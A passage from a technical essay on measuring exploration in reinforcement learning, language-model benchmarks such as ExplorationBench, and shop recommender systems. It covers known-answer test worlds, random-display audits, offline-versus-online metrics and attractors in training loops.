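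*Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (2022) rejects such indirect measures for this reason and counts the maze cells each agent visited. Counting cells removes the learner from the comparison but brings back the problems of measuring spread. It also favours methods that aim to visit many cells, and the paper notes that Go-Explore is the only algorithm in its comparison that explicitly does so. A safer approach is to train several kinds of learner on each dataset and check whether the ranking of the datasets stays the same.

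### Tests in worlds with known answers

In an artificial world, the designers know what there is to find. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) uses this knowledge to measure how exploration scales with difficulty. The suite, called bsuite, includes a version of the deep-sea grid in which the chest always holds treasure. Each agent gets 10,000 episodes on grids from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50.

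On an N × N grid, random actions reach the treasure with probability 2^(−N) in each episode. At N = 10, this is about ten successes in 10,000 episodes, so an agent without any exploration method may still learn the task. At N = 20, the chance of even one success in as many episodes is only about 1%. Testing on a single small grid could therefore make very different methods look alike. Of three standard agents, only Bootstrapped DQN, which keeps several value estimates to guide exploration, scaled well to large grids.

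Exploration is also hard to measure in language models because the answer may already be in their training text. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using two artificial worlds whose rules contradict familiar knowledge. AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules to discover, and AlienLogic is a system of formal proofs with 24. In AlienCode, for example, a program that would normally print 100 prints 127.

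Each model gets an inaccurate manual and some worked examples. It then has four rounds to write test programs or proofs, called *probes*, and see the results. Afterwards it must solve 70 new tasks without running anything. An interpreter or proof checker grades the answers.

The researchers tested ten models. In some runs the models chose their own probes, and in others they received either a fixed series or a replay of the probes from their own best run. The table gives the median accuracy in AlienCode across models.

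| Source of the probes | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen by the model, best of three runs | 67.4% |
| Chosen by the model, average of three runs | 43.0% |
| Replayed from the model's best run, one run | 41.2% |
| Fixed series, one run | 5.7% |

The choice of probes matters, since accuracy with the fixed series was very low. Without any feedback, no model exceeded 11%. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that models do better when they design the experiments themselves than when they see the same results replayed. The evidence for this is weaker because they compare the best of three runs with a single replay. The average self-directed run did only slightly better than the replay, although the replay had the advantage of using probes from the best run. In AlienLogic, even the best of three self-directed runs did about as well as the replay.

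The benchmark also helps separate how well a model explores from how well it uses what it finds. Every AlienCode run used nearly the same number of tool calls (45 to 48 of the 48 permitted), yet one model finished one run with 5.7% and another with 79.0%. When a model had correctly stated all the rules a task required, it still failed the task 27% of the time. In AlienLogic, models given the full rules before exploring scored 96–100%, above every model's best result from exploration, so the main difficulty there was finding the rules.

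Both worlds are deterministic, and a mistaken probe costs only one attempt. The results may not carry over to noisy or dangerous experiments.

### Checking a live system

A real shop has no complete list of what it could discover, but it can collect data that its recommender did not choose. Suppose a shop with 1,000 items gets 100,000 visits a day and shows a random item on 1% of them. Before training on these 1,000 displays, it compares the recommender's predictions with the clicks. If the predicted click rate is 2% and the observed rate is 4%, the predictions are too low for items the recommender rarely shows. The standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so one day of data is enough to detect such a gap.

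Finding out which items it underrates takes much longer, because each item gets only about one random display a day. After 100 days, an item's estimated click rate still has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Testing a new policy is also slow, because a random display matches the policy's choice only once in 1,000 visits. If the shop chose at random among each visitor's ten best candidates, one visit in ten would match, but the shop would learn nothing about items outside those ten.

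Single random displays also can't show how a policy changes people over time. For that, the shop needs a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of visitors who get a different policy for weeks or months.

Another check is to plant items of known value, like the treasure in the deep-sea grid. The shop could take 20 products that sell well, hide their sales history from a test version of the recommender, and count how many it finds within a month. If it finds five, the estimated discovery rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. The rate for new products may be lower, because popular products probably resemble others that the recommender already recommends often.

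An independent audit tests a system with data or judgment from outside it. For example, a stronger model checked R-Zero's questions, and an adversary beat KataGo. An audit is less useful if the auditor shares the system's data, because both may have the same gaps. If an audit finds nothing, that result covers only what the auditor tried.

### Do offline scores predict online performance?

Most researchers can't run live tests, so they judge recommenders on stored data. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) compared scores on stored data with simulated online performance for 11 recommenders in six environments. They trained each recommender on an initial dataset, then let it recommend items and retrain on the results.

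Recommenders with better offline scores generally earned higher ratings online, but beyond a certain point, further improvements in the offline score made little difference to online ratings. One exception ranked items about as poorly as random choice on the offline data, but did much better online because its recommendations shifted users' tastes towards certain topics. When the researchers kept tastes fixed, its advantage disappeared.

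These results make offline scores look more reliable than a real shop should expect, because the initial data came from randomly chosen pairs of users and items. A real shop's log comes from an earlier recommender, and that can greatly inflate offline scores, as the test on Yahoo news clicks showed.

Krauth and colleagues also tested exploration with only 1,000 initial ratings. For two recommenders, they measured the prediction error on the items each recommended and the error over all users and items, which can be known only in a simulation. Every exploration rule reduced the overall error. But for one recommender, exploration increased the error on recommended items and lowered users' ratings. An engineer who saw only that system's records would conclude that exploration had made its predictions worse, although its predictions over the whole catalogue had improved. For the other recommender,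 the greedy version had the larger error on recommended items. The experiment used one trial per setting.

In the 2021 live test with extra rewards for new topics, users preferred the version with lower offline accuracy. The offline test measured how well the system predicted past choices, while the live test measured how people responded to new ones.

### Measuring where the loop is heading

All these measures describe a system at one time or over one period, but engineers also want to know what state or states repeated training will lead it to. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* asks what *attractors* look like in reinforcement learning, where the policy and its data change together. An attractor is a state, or a repeating set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points. The agenda also asks whether theories of ordinary training can extend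 to this case, a question on which the institute says it knows of no prior work.

"Performative Prediction" gives conditions under which retraining simple models converges to a fixed point, but it doesn't describe how a large network's exploration changes over months of training. An engineer could study this by starting several copies of a loop with different initial data and tracking measures such as entropy, pass@k and prediction error on random displays. If the copies move towards the same values, they may share an attractor. But two shops could have the same entropy and error while one sells only tents and the other only stoves, so the engineer would also need to compare what the copies do.
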